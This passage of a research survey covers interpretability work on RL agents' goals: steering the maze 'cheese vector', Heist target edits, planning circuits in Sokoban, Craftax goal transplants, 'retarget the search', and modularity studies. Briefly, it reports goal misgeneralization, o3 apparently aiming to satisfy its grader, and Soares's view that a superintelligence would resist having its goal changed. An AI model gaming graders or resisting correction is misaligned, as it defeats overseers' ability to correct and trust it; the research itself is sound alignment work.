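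In a follow-up post, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, describes a *top-right vector*. Grietzer had noticed that passages to the extreme top-right corner attract the mouse, so Turner compared the network's activations in a maze with those in a version that had such a passage added. Adding the difference drew the mouse to the corner, often in other mazes too, but adding twenty times the difference wrecked its behaviour. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

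Each vector works in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector doesn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector doesn't keep it away from the corner. Turner could not explain why. He found that subtracting the cheese vector worked on all the related networks that ever detoured to reach cheese, so the result isn't limited to one network.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examined the same network closer to its output and found a channel that pushes the mouse upwards. In mazes like those in training, high activity in this channel almost always meant that the way to the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up at about 95% of forks where activity was high, but this usually led away from the cheese. Setting the channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right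 corner from 40% to 52%. The edit removed a push that is rarely useful in those mazes, but it did not give the mouse a new target.

### Three keys and a gem

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* (2026), based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studied an agent that has to find several objects, whereas the maze has only one. In the game Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks between it and a gem. The study used a smaller network than Mini and colleagues', with five convolutional layers instead of 15, and trained it until it played almost perfectly.

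The agent had learned to seek keys even when it didn't need them. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, it went for the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem. Langosco and colleagues had found similar behavior in their own version of Heist, where agents went out of their way to collect every key even though half the keys were useless.

To see how the network represents its target, the researcher replayed the same walk through a T-shaped maze with a different object at the end each time. In the later layers, all four objects shared the same channels, whose activations rose and fell almost in parallel across objects, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, but at different levels. The researcher then tested whether the level identifies the target by adding the same number to every activation in a layer, and this changed the target.

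| Layer edited | Number added to every activation | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| Late layer | 0 | blue key, 93% |
| Late layer | +4.8 | green key, 94% |
| Late layer | −5.8 | red key, 52% |
| Earlier layer | +0.3 | red key, 75% |
| Earlier layer | +0.4 | gem, 12% |

With edits to the late layer, the agent collected the red key at most 52% of the time at any setting. Editing the first layer worked best for the gem, which the agent then collected up to 50% of the time. The agent could still navigate after these edits, but nobody could predict which number would make it go to which target.

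The study's explanation is that strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object rise to nearly zero. Setting the activations in three arms of the cross to zero sent the agent into the fourth arm every time. When the researcher shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the arms with zeroed activations, whatever was in them.

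Some of these edits push the network into states it would never reach in normal play. In a related experiment that changed one channel at one location, most successful edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Such edits show that the weights can respond in this way, but the network may choose its targets differently in normal play. The zeroed arms are better evidence, since zero is a normal value. Most of the results also come from a single checkpoint. The negative regions appeared at other checkpoints too, but the roles of individual channels shifted.

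### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

One reader of the 2023 blog post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving real cheese changes what the mouse sees but not what it wants, and an edit that imitates the move might do the same. If so, channel 55 would hold an editable belief rather than an editable goal, and the aim of reaching cheese would stay fixed in the weights, much as o3's aim of satisfying its grader seemed to stay fixed when its beliefs about the grader changed.

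Subtracting the cheese vector within a single maze can't show whether it removes the mouse's desire for cheese or its sight of it, since the mouse would head for the corner either way. Using a vector from another maze can help distinguish the two. A vector that removes the desire should work wherever the cheese is, while one that removes the sight of cheese at one place should work only when the cheese is there. Mini and colleagues found that the vector transfers only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze.

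The belief reading also explains why adding the cheese vector does nothing: the mouse already knows the cheese is there. If adding the vector strengthened a desire instead, the mouse should have turned towards the cheese more often. This evidence is weaker, because subtracting the top-right vector also does nothing, and there is no similar explanation for that.

The top-right vector works in many mazes, which makes it look more like a desire, but a vector that encoded only a place would also transfer between most large mazes, because the corner is in a similar place in each. When Turner took the vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse went to the middle, perhaps because the small maze's corner was nearer the middle of the picture. The vector also comes from a change in the walls, so it may represent an open passage.

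The team replied that any motivation in a network will be made of simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own. In their view, wanting cheese consists of having a circuit that steers the mouse toward a location and normally gets that location from the cheese. They added that the channels feed different computations, each of which steers the mouse toward cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affects a smaller part of the maze than editing channel 55. *High level interpretability* (2023) similarly counts the target's location as part of an agent's objective if the agent uses it to choose a path.

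This reply is fair for the maze network, which seems to use the cheese's location only to go there. Representing "the cheese is in this square", combined with a fixed habit of going to cheese, produces the same moves as representing "go to this square". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) notes that looking for goals inside a model assumes they correspond to distinct states, and this network may have no state that is only a goal. The search is also unusually easy in the maze because the target is visible. *Searching for Goals* reports a similar search in the survival game Craftax, which failed, as the next section describes.

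The distinction matters more for an agent that uses one fact for several purposes. The reader who raised the objection argued that editing a capable agent's beliefs would not reliably control complicated behaviour, such as putting red balls in a blue basket. A false belief can also affect everything else the agent uses it for, and new observations might correct it.

Researchers could test more cleanly whether an edit changes a belief or a desire by training a mouse to approach cheese in mazes with a white background and avoid it in mazes with a grey one. If an edit to channels like 55 changes a belief, the mouse should approach the edited square in white mazes and avoid it in grey ones. An edit to the desire should make the mouse avoid cheese in a white maze, wherever the cheese is. Brown and Young's mazes with two objects would allow another version, in which a single edit to the desire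 would have to reverse the agent's preference however the objects were arranged.

The same question applies to the Heist agent. Its activations rise as it collects keys, so raising them artificially may make it act as if it already had the blue key, without changing its goal of collecting whatever comes next. Researchers could test this by putting the green key behind the blue lock and adding the offset that normally sends the agent to the green key. If the offset changes the agent's goal to the green key but leaves its knowledge intact, the agent should fetch the blue key first, because it needs that key to open the lock. If the offset makes the agent act as if it already had the blue key, it should go straight to the lock.

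## Planning agents in Sokoban and Craftax

The edits to the maze network moved one target around a small picture. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a much more ambitious edit, which he called "just retarget the search". He assumes that a capable AI will contain a search process that can work towards many goals, and that its concepts will be close enough to human ones for people to recognise them. Researchers would find the AI's concept of what they want it to pursue, such as its user's intention, and make that concept the goal of the search.

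If this worked, it would no longer matter that training had given the AI the wrong goal. People would still have to choose the right one, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

### Why training might produce a general search

Wentworth's follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan for it. His example is an acquaintance who, over a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, write moderation rules for a website, and ship books abroad by Christmas. The man did most of these tasks only once, so he can't have had a specialised routine for each.

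He expects the same in trained networks mainly because training favours compact solutions. If a policy needs few parameters, the rest are free to vary, so more networks implement that policy and training is more likely to find one. When an agent faces varied problems, one general search needs fewer parameters than many specialised routines. A search that accepts new goals can also call itself on parts of a problem. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it can first plan the drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

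Any practical search needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb for where to look first. Wentworth argues that these usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a rough guide to reaching any destination.

In the comments, Ivan Vendrov disputes the compactness argument. If it were right, he says, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but in practice performance collapses after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replies that leaving half of the directions in parameter space free would already be a large effect. Vendrov accepts that calling a search on subproblems is useful, but thinks this favours search only in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, and not in transformers.

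### Heuristics that serve one goal

Rohin Shah, who came up with the noughts-and-crosses players in the first section, questioned whether such a search would be retargetable. He asked why training wouldn't fill an agent's search with heuristics specific to its goal if it has only ever had one. No agent can examine every plan. If it considers ten and picks the best, most of the selection happened when it came up with those ten, and a new target would only change which of them it picks.

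Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine. Its search could in principle pursue any aim on the board, but it is fast because its heuristics estimate which moves are likely to win. If its goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would need recomputing from scratch. The engine would play for pawns, but badly, until it had learned new heuristics. MuZero would have the same problem with a new reward predictor.

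Some commenters replied that an AI able to handle many unfamiliar tasks must rely on fairly general methods, and that more specialised AIs are less dangerous. One added that a retargeted AI could be inefficient and still good enough if it didn't have to compete with unmodified AIs. Wentworth clarified that he would change only the outermost goal and let the search set its own subgoals. Shah found this design plausible, but still expected search to play a minor role in real systems.

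Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects the first powerful AIs to be a tangle of parts with no distinct goal that people could retarget. He has said that some readers misunderstand his writing about the difficulty of aiming an AI, taking him to mean that an AI will have a clean slot for its goal and that the hard part is filling it correctly. He thinks that building an AI with anything like a stable slot would itself require a mastery that people are unlikely to reach by default. In his view, a superintelligence would probably reorganize itself until it had something like one, but by then it wouldn't let anyone change it.

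### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The argument so far has been theoretical. Some of the best evidence about what training actually produces comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban well without a built-in world model. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers. It runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

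The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, predicts their consequences to evaluate them, and lets them influence what it does. They looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". A linear probe that read only the agent's internal activations for one square predicted both facts far better than a probe that read the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets.

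The routes improved as the network computed. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and the decoded plan increasingly matched its later behaviour. In some levels the network began with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one, apparently after detecting that the first was blocked. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time.

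In the AXRP podcast interview *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on this study, describes a related behavior. A similar network often paces back and forth at the start of a level without pushing anything. Most of the pacing disappears if researchers let the network process the opening position several times before it moves. The network seems to have learned to use pacing to get extra computation before it pushes a box.

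To test whether the agent acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the results for the network's first and last layers.

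| Edit | Layer | Probe's vectors | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | first | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's own route | last | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | first | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Route of a box | last | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits to the last layer clearly outperformed random vectors, though the results for random vectors varied a lot between sets. The agent evidently carries out the plan that the probes decode.

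### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced planning to the weights of a network of the same design. The network has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest GPT-2. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory by hand and found that 59 store parts of the plan. A channel for "right", for instance, is active on the squares from which a box or the agent will later move right.

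They then erased what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 plan channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased.

The network builds a route piece by piece:

1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and activate the plan channels on the squares next to them.
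2. Small filters, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen these beginnings by a square at a time. If "right" is active on one square, a kernel activates it on the next square to the right. Some kernels work forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels add turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route, which erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge.
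4. Where two routes for a box compete, the more active one suppresses the other.

The kernels encode where each move leads, so they are part of a transition model that the network learned in training without being designed to have one. The theorem about competent agents doesn't cover this network, which accepts no goal as input, so the partial model is an empirical finding that the theorem didn't predict. The model is also fairly general. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied the strength of the kernels by 1.4. They also found the extension kernels and the suppression of weaker routes in four other networks that they trained separately.

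Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The concern behind the term is that such a system's goal may differ from the one it was trained on, and they found a small difference here. Their slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, list rewards of 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, 10 for solving the level and −0.1 for every step. The plan channels don't represent the penalty for steps. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a short route connects a box to its target sooner and then suppresses the competing routes. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

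A network can contain a search that doesn't determine its final output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a chess network can find a solution by looking ahead, and that the solution can affect its later processing, but that learned heuristics can still override it when the network chooses a move. Giving such a network's search a new target might therefore change its play less than expected.

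### A new route to the same target

Every edited Sokoban agent that counted as a success still solved the level, with all of its boxes on targets, so the edits did not retarget the agent. The planner in the ring shows the difference between changing a plan and changing a goal. If someone overwrote its plan so that it walked anticlockwise from room 0, it would still end up in room 2, because the number that stores its destination would be unchanged. The next time it made a plan, it would go clockwise again. Bush and colleagues reapplied their "never" edit at every step, which makes sense for a network that keeps replanning towards the same end.

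Changing the goal would mean, for example, getting the agent to push boxes into corners and leave the targets empty. In Taufeeque and colleagues' account, the closest thing to a goal is the set of weights that start routes at target squares. The edits described above do not change those weights. An edit that made an empty floor square look like a target might bring a box there, but it could do so just by giving the network a false belief about where the target is. The cheese channels in the maze network raise the same ambiguity.

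Sokoban offers some evidence that the network's knowledge is separate from the location of its targets. Targets are in different places in every level, and the network uses the same kernels to extend routes to all of them, so its knowledge of how boxes move doesn't depend on where they have to go. But the goal of putting boxes on targets never varied in training, and these experiments don't show that it could vary.

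In the AXRP interview, Garriga-Alonso attributes this to training that selected strongly for the single goal of solving the level, which requires planning. He thinks most trained networks are probably less coherent, with a few extra tendencies such as going right. Sokoban is therefore a good place to look for planning, but not for goals that someone could swap. *Searching for Goals* calls retargeting infeasible there.

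### Probing for goals in Craftax

Thomas Bush, the lead author of the first Sokoban study, therefore turned to Craftax, the survival game in which LEO learned 512 goals. A player has to eat, fight, gather materials and make tools, so an agent might be pursuing any one of many goals at a given moment. In *Searching for Goals*, he describes training a transformer with about 5 million parameters on the game for a billion steps. It had no world model or goal input, but it had access to stored past observations.

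Bush trained linear probes to predict which of several goals the agent was about to pursue. They were very accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation. For example, if the agent is carrying wood and coal, anyone could guess from its inventory that it may soon make a torch. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the network stores any information about goals beyond what is visible on the screen. Bush also added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations, as he had done in Sokoban, but this time the agent did not pursue other goals.

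### Transplanting a goal

His second method changed the agent's weights. He made copies of the agent and trained each for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows, making torches or building bridges across water. A penalty discouraged large changes to the weights. He then found the weights that had changed most in a copy and copied only those into the original agent.

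Transferring 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, from a copy that had gone through extra training was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as that copy. The original agent started hunting cows or building bridges, depending on which copy the weights came from.

Someone can strengthen a goal the agent already has, but the agent doesn't seem to have a goal slot, meaning a common place where an arbitrary new goal could be written. If it had one, training it to hunt cows and training it to make torches should have changed mostly the same weights, but to different values. Bush compared the weights that changed most under different rewards and concluded that the agent has separate sets of weights tied to particular goals.

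Overall, Bush thinks the agent has goal-specific reflexes that can be retargeted to some extent, but no general long-range reasoning that someone could aim at a goal. Training it to gather coal, for example, may just strengthen a habit of going to coal when it is nearby. He considers the weight experiments inconclusive about whether the agent does anything more sophisticated. This roughly fits Shah's objection that an agent trained on one reward function would end up with mostly machinery for the particular things that earned reward.

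### How much the Craftax result rules out

The probing result is only limited evidence that the network doesn't store goals. If the situation nearly always makes one goal the sensible choice, a probe on the raw observation will do well whether or not the network stores that goal. A more informative test would use moments that look identical on screen but in which the agent has different things to do because of its history. The probes were also linear, and a linear probe can miss information that a network contains. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports, for example, that a language model encoded its rough map of a grid non-linearly. Bush could also test only the goals he had thought of.

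The transplants also have less interesting explanations. Bush got the idea from research on language models, where moving a small share of the weights from a fine-tuned model also recovers much of what the model learned in fine-tuning. A small set of weights may therefore be typical of fine-tuning and reveal little about goals. His penalty on large changes probably also helped keep the set small. Hunting cows and making torches require different skills, so the separate sets of weights may partly contain those skills. Finally, each transplant needed a copy that had already been through ordinary training on the new goal, so the method doesn't pass the location test.

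In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) suggest that recurrent networks without a world model can do more than react by reflex. They modified Craftax into ForageWorld, where an agent has to find food and water and avoid predators in an area of 96 by 96 squares, of which it sees only 9 by 11 at a time. It earns the most reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. In a new area, the agents first explored in widening loops, then returned by direct routes to places they had found earlier. They preferred patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators.

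An agent that reacts only to what is on screen can't do this, and replacing the recurrent network with one that had no memory made performance much worse. But an agent with memory could do it without searching through possible futures, by learning a habit of heading for a remembered patch whenever it gets hungry. Some of the agents also had extra training in tracking their own position, which helped them in large areas. Bush's transformer had a memory too, so the two studies may differ more in what the researchers looked for than in what the agents could do.

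The 2026 Heist study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, contrasts more directly with the Craftax result. Adding a single number to a layer's activations changed which object the agent collected, with no further training. Linear probes on one of the middle layers identified the agent's next target with 99.3% accuracy, while probes on the first layer did no better than chance. Towards the end of the network, information about the target faded and information about which way to move grew stronger, as if the network first selects a target and then computes how to reach it. However, the agent always needs the objects in the same order, so, as in Craftax, a probe could identify the next target from information about what is left in the maze.

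*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* tries to avoid this problem by changing only the reward. A small agent in a 4-by-4 grid earned a high reward for picking up a blue key in one training period, a purple key in the next, and then a blue key again. At first it needed more than one period to learn either task, but later it recovered within a single period after each change and scored 0.9 to 0.95 out of a possible 1 on both. The author infers that the network contains a separate goal that training can quickly switch, but had not yet found or edited it. Fast switching could also come from shared skills, since both tasks involve dodging the same obstacle and picking up keys. The fast switching does fit the Craftax transplants, where changing a small part of the network was enough to redirect the rest.

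The Sokoban and Craftax agents also differ in design, which may help explain why only the Sokoban agent turned out to plan. Its network is recurrent and the Craftax agent is a transformer, so the difference in planning fits Vendrov's argument. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrence, so the game itself probably matters more. In Sokoban, a single bad push can mean failure, while a Craftax agent can get quite far by reacting sensibly to what it sees. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

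Bush suggests that the lack of a general place for goals might matter less for agents built on language models. He could redirect his Craftax agent only towards things it had learned to do for reward, whereas a model trained on vast amounts of text may already have learned almost any goal people would want it to pursue.

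## Experiments on whether varied goals make networks modular

The Sokoban and Craftax agents differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which differences made only one of them plan. A controlled experiment changes only the goals and then measures the resulting networks. Most such experiments don't use reinforcement learning. Some evolve small networks through random mutation and selection, and others train networks on examples with known answers. They are still relevant to whether agents separate goals from knowledge, because all these methods, like reinforcement learning, keep whatever performs well. If varied goals lead evolution or supervised training to solve a shared subproblem once, separately from whatever differs between goals, they may have a similar effect on agents.

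### Goals that change but share subproblems

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that networks become modular when their goals keep changing but share the same subproblems. One test problem is an artificial retina with eight pixels. Certain patterns on the left half count as objects, as do slightly different patterns on the right half. One goal is to answer "true" only if both sides have an object, and another is to answer "true" if either side does. The network must recognise the objects for both goals, and only the last step changes, from AND to OR. Recognition roughly corresponds to knowledge here, and the last step to the goal.

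To measure modularity, researchers divide a network's nodes into groups and calculate

Q = Σ [ l/m − (k/2m)² ], summed over the groups

where m is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside a group, and k is the number of connection ends attached to the group's nodes. The second term is the share of connections expected inside the group by chance. Suppose a network has two groups of three nodes, with every node connected to the other two in its group and a single connection between the groups. Then m = 7, and each group has l = 3 and k = 7, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Treating all six nodes as one group gives 0. A network's score is the value for its best division.

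In early simulations summarised by Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, networks that evolved under *modularly varying goals* became modular and adapted quickly to new goals, while those that evolved under a fixed goal did neither. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses a simpler mathematical model to suggest why switching goals can also speed up evolution dramatically.

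The networks never receive the goal as an input, so evolution has to rewire them each time the goal changes. Their quick adaptation is closer to fast retraining than to passing the swap test.

### Modules from a cost on connections

Clune and colleagues showed that a network can become modular without a change of goal. They evolved retina networks for 25,000 generations with AND as the only goal. In half the runs, selection also favoured networks with short connections, although this preference applied only 25% of the time. They then switched the goal for networks that had reached perfect accuracy and counted the generations needed to adapt. The last three rows of the table give medians.

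| Result | Selection for accuracy only | Selection for accuracy and short connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

To find out why, Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Perfectly accurate networks existed at every level of modularity, so selection for accuracy alone did not favor modular ones. But the perfectly accurate networks with the lowest connection cost were modular.

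Switching goals produced at most about as much modularity as the connection cost did, and less when the goals changed slowly. Combining the two produced more modularity than either alone. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also led to modules arranged in a hierarchy. Without the cost, this did not happen even when the task was hierarchical.

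But a high Q does not prove that a network has separated its subproblems. Clune and colleagues found that the connection cost also raised modularity on a task that requires information from the whole retina at once, although by less than on the original task.

Varying the goals doesn't always make networks modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose targets alternated over time. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the target changed. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, by contrast, a single set of genes had to produce different patterns under different conditions, and modules evolved because they kept new patterns from disrupting old ones. This second setup resembles a goal-conditioned agent more closely, since one network has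 to serve every goal without being rewired.

### Attempts with gradient descent

Evolution by random mutation may favour modules for reasons that don't apply to gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's weights together. Clune and colleagues mention an older learning network that became more modular when it minimised connection length, but other learning algorithms did not reproduce the result.

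Informal attempts to reproduce the effect of varying goals in ordinary neural networks have had mixed results. One on the retina problem failed to match the original findings. In another, some networks always had to predict the sum x + y of two handwritten digits, while others had to predict ax + by, with a and b changing during training. Replacing one digit changed the internal activations by 0.68 of their size in the first group and 0.55 in the second. A smaller change suggests that the network processes the digits more separately, but there were only about four runs, and the experimenter was not satisfied with the measure.

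The connection cost has worked with gradient descent in reinforcement learning. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small agents to move through grids. They gave every neuron a position and added a penalty for each weight w between neurons a distance d apart:

penalty = λ log((d − d₀)|w| + 1)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and d₀ adjusts how much length matters relative to the weight's size. For a weight of 1, raising d − d₀ from 1 to 3 doubles the penalty. During training, the method also swapped neurons' positions when this shortened important connections.

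As the penalty strength λ grew, the networks split into modules for different directions of movement, one for left and right and another for up and down. Average returns fell moderately. In one task, the agent had to go to whichever of two keys an input specified, so it had a true goal input. Both movement modules used that input at every value of λ, because the correct movement in each direction depends on which key is the target. The modules therefore divided the task by direction rather than separating the goal from everything else. The experiment's design also made this division easy, since the agent received the objects' positions as separate coordinates.

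Soligo and colleagues found that modules emerged as they strengthened the penalty, so having two possible goals was apparently not enough to produce them. But modules can be useful once they exist. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a function-learning task in which only the modular network, of three designs, generalised far beyond its training data.

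### What a rule input changes

Counting connections can miss structure in how a network's activity unfolds. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for such structure in recurrent networks that had learned 15 tasks common in experiments on animals. In one task, the network receives a direction, retains it after the signal disappears, and responds in the same direction when cued. Another task requires a response in the opposite direction. Throughout each trial, a *rule input* of 15 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, specifies the task.

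Leaving out noise, the network's activity h changes according to

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W h + V u + b)

where u contains the rule and the other inputs, W and V are learned weights, b is a learned constant, τ sets the speed, and σ keeps activity positive. The recurrent weights W are the same for every task. Changing the rule only adds a different constant to the input of each unit.

Driscoll and colleagues studied the effect of this constant by finding *fixed points*, patterns of activity that would stay the same if the inputs did. After the signal disappeared, the network stored the signal's direction as a position on a ring of fixed points. When the researchers gradually changed the rule input from the "same direction" task to the "opposite direction" task, the ring moved smoothly without breaking up, which suggests that both tasks use the same memory. Earlier, while the signal was present, the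 rule determined which of two fixed points the activity moved towards. From there, the activity entered the shared ring at the position for the correct response.

The researchers call such reusable patterns *dynamical motifs*. To test whether the tasks depended on them, they silenced clusters of units. For example, silencing a cluster involved in opposite responses left the fixed points for same-direction responses almost unchanged. Responding immediately in the opposite direction and two tasks that compare successive signals shared little with other tasks, and each had its own motif.

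Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, which suggests that networks do not share them merely for lack of room for separate copies. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that trained agents will share knowledge between goals, since limited capacity is a weak reason to expect sharing in large networks. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the motifs are shared because the tasks have subtasks in common, and perhaps also because of gradient descent.

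They also tried to add a task by changing only the rule. They trained networks on every task except one, which required remembering a direction and responding in the opposite direction. They then froze all the weights and learned a single new vector for the missing rule. The networks learned the task quickly. Pretraining on just two tasks worked about as well if one involved opposite responses and the other involved memory. When neither task involved opposite responses, learning was much slower or failed. Tasks with unusual motifs were generally harder to add this way.

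An earlier network trained on 20 tasks could perform the same memory task without new training when researchers combined the rule inputs for three other tasks. They added the input for "respond in the opposite direction" to the input for "remember and respond in the same direction", then subtracted the input for "respond in the same direction". Similar arithmetic failed for a task that required matching two signals.

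The networks pass the novelty test fairly convincingly for goals made of familiar parts. The results are weaker evidence about sharing facts, because these tasks have no map or physics that could change. The shared motifs are skills, such as holding a direction in memory. Some of these skills, such as reversing a direction, are also part of what the task requires, so it is hard to separate goal from knowledge here.

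*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that, with reinforcement learning as well as supervised learning, training on several tasks led networks to form representations that helped them learn new tasks from a few examples.

### Seven tasks about one map

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on a world of 5,075 real cities on a flat map, each with a random identification number. The networks learned to complete lines of text such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities, without ever receiving the cities' coordinates. The six other tasks were to find the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction, or the perimeter of a shape, and to tell whether a city lies inside a shape or whether two lines cross. The task name at the start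 of each line, such as "dist", works like a goal input, although the networks answer questions instead of acting.

Networks trained on a single task mostly learned the map, in the sense that linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates. But their internal arrangement of the cities varied by task. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, and the angle task produced something closer to a flat sheet. Networks could not learn the line-crossing task alone, but they could learn it alongside any other task.

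To compare two networks, Park used a measure called centred kernel alignment. For each network, it lists how similar the internal representations of every pair of cities are. If K and L are the two lists, after centring, the score is

⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if the networks arrange the cities identically apart from rotation and overall scale.

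Training on more tasks raised the similarity score between networks, even when they had no task in common. For networks trained on two or three tasks each, the score levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. Single-task networks were about as accurate on their own tasks, so better performance doesn't explain the convergence. One proposed explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. In a network trained on all seven tasks, a world map was visible in the main directions of variation, without any probe.

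### Adding Atlantis

Park then taught the seven-task network about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, collectively called Atlantis, which left all the old answers unchanged. The network trained on 100,000 examples of a single task involving Atlantis, mixed with some of its original data so that it wouldn't forget the other cities and tasks. If all seven tasks used one map, learning the new cities' locations from one task should have let the network answer every kind of question about them.

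The scores ran from 0, meaning no improvement on Atlantis, to about 1, meaning answers as good as those for ordinary cities. The scale was logarithmic for numerical tasks. For example, if the error was 1,000 for Atlantis before the extra training and 10 for ordinary cities, reducing the Atlantis error to 100 would score 0.5.

The results depended heavily on which task introduced the new Atlantis cities. The network improved substantially on all the other tasks when it learned about the cities through angles, but it could use them only for distances when it learned about them through distances.

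Park next trained the network on each of the 21 pairs of tasks. The simplest expectation is that a network trained on a pair should do as well on each question as one trained on only the better of the two tasks. Networks trained on pairs that included distance tended to do worse than this, so the distance examples interfered with learning from the other task.

Probes showed a similar failure inside the network. Park trained them to read the coordinates of 4,000 ordinary cities from the network's activations, then applied them to the cities of Atlantis. The probes' errors were nearly ten times as large when the extra training included distances as when it did not. Atlantis's location in the ocean did not cause these errors, because a network that had Atlantis in its original training data placed those cities as accurately as any others.

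According to Park, training on distances stores the new cities in parts of the representation that the other tasks don't use. The network may use a shared map to answer questions, while gradient descent bypasses that map when it updates the weights. Park calls this modularity in the forward pass without modularity in the backward pass. The same possibility makes the Craftax result harder to interpret. Training on different rewards changed different weights, but separate updates don't prove that the original agent stored its knowledge separately.

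The convergence is good evidence that varied tasks push networks towards a common representation of their world. But the network passed the sharing test only when it learned about the new cities through angles, and failed when it learned about them through distances. In the ring, the equivalent would be an agent that discovers a closed passage and can use that fact for every destination if it was heading to room 2, but for only one destination if it was heading to room 4. An agent with a memory might avoid this problem by storing the new fact there instead of in its weights.

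Park tested only small transformers of one design and does not know why the distance task behaves differently. Among networks trained on one task each, the one trained on distance had the representation least like the others, and this dissimilarity partly predicted which tasks would fail to pass on knowledge of new cities. This is only a correlation, so making the representations more alike might not fix the problem.
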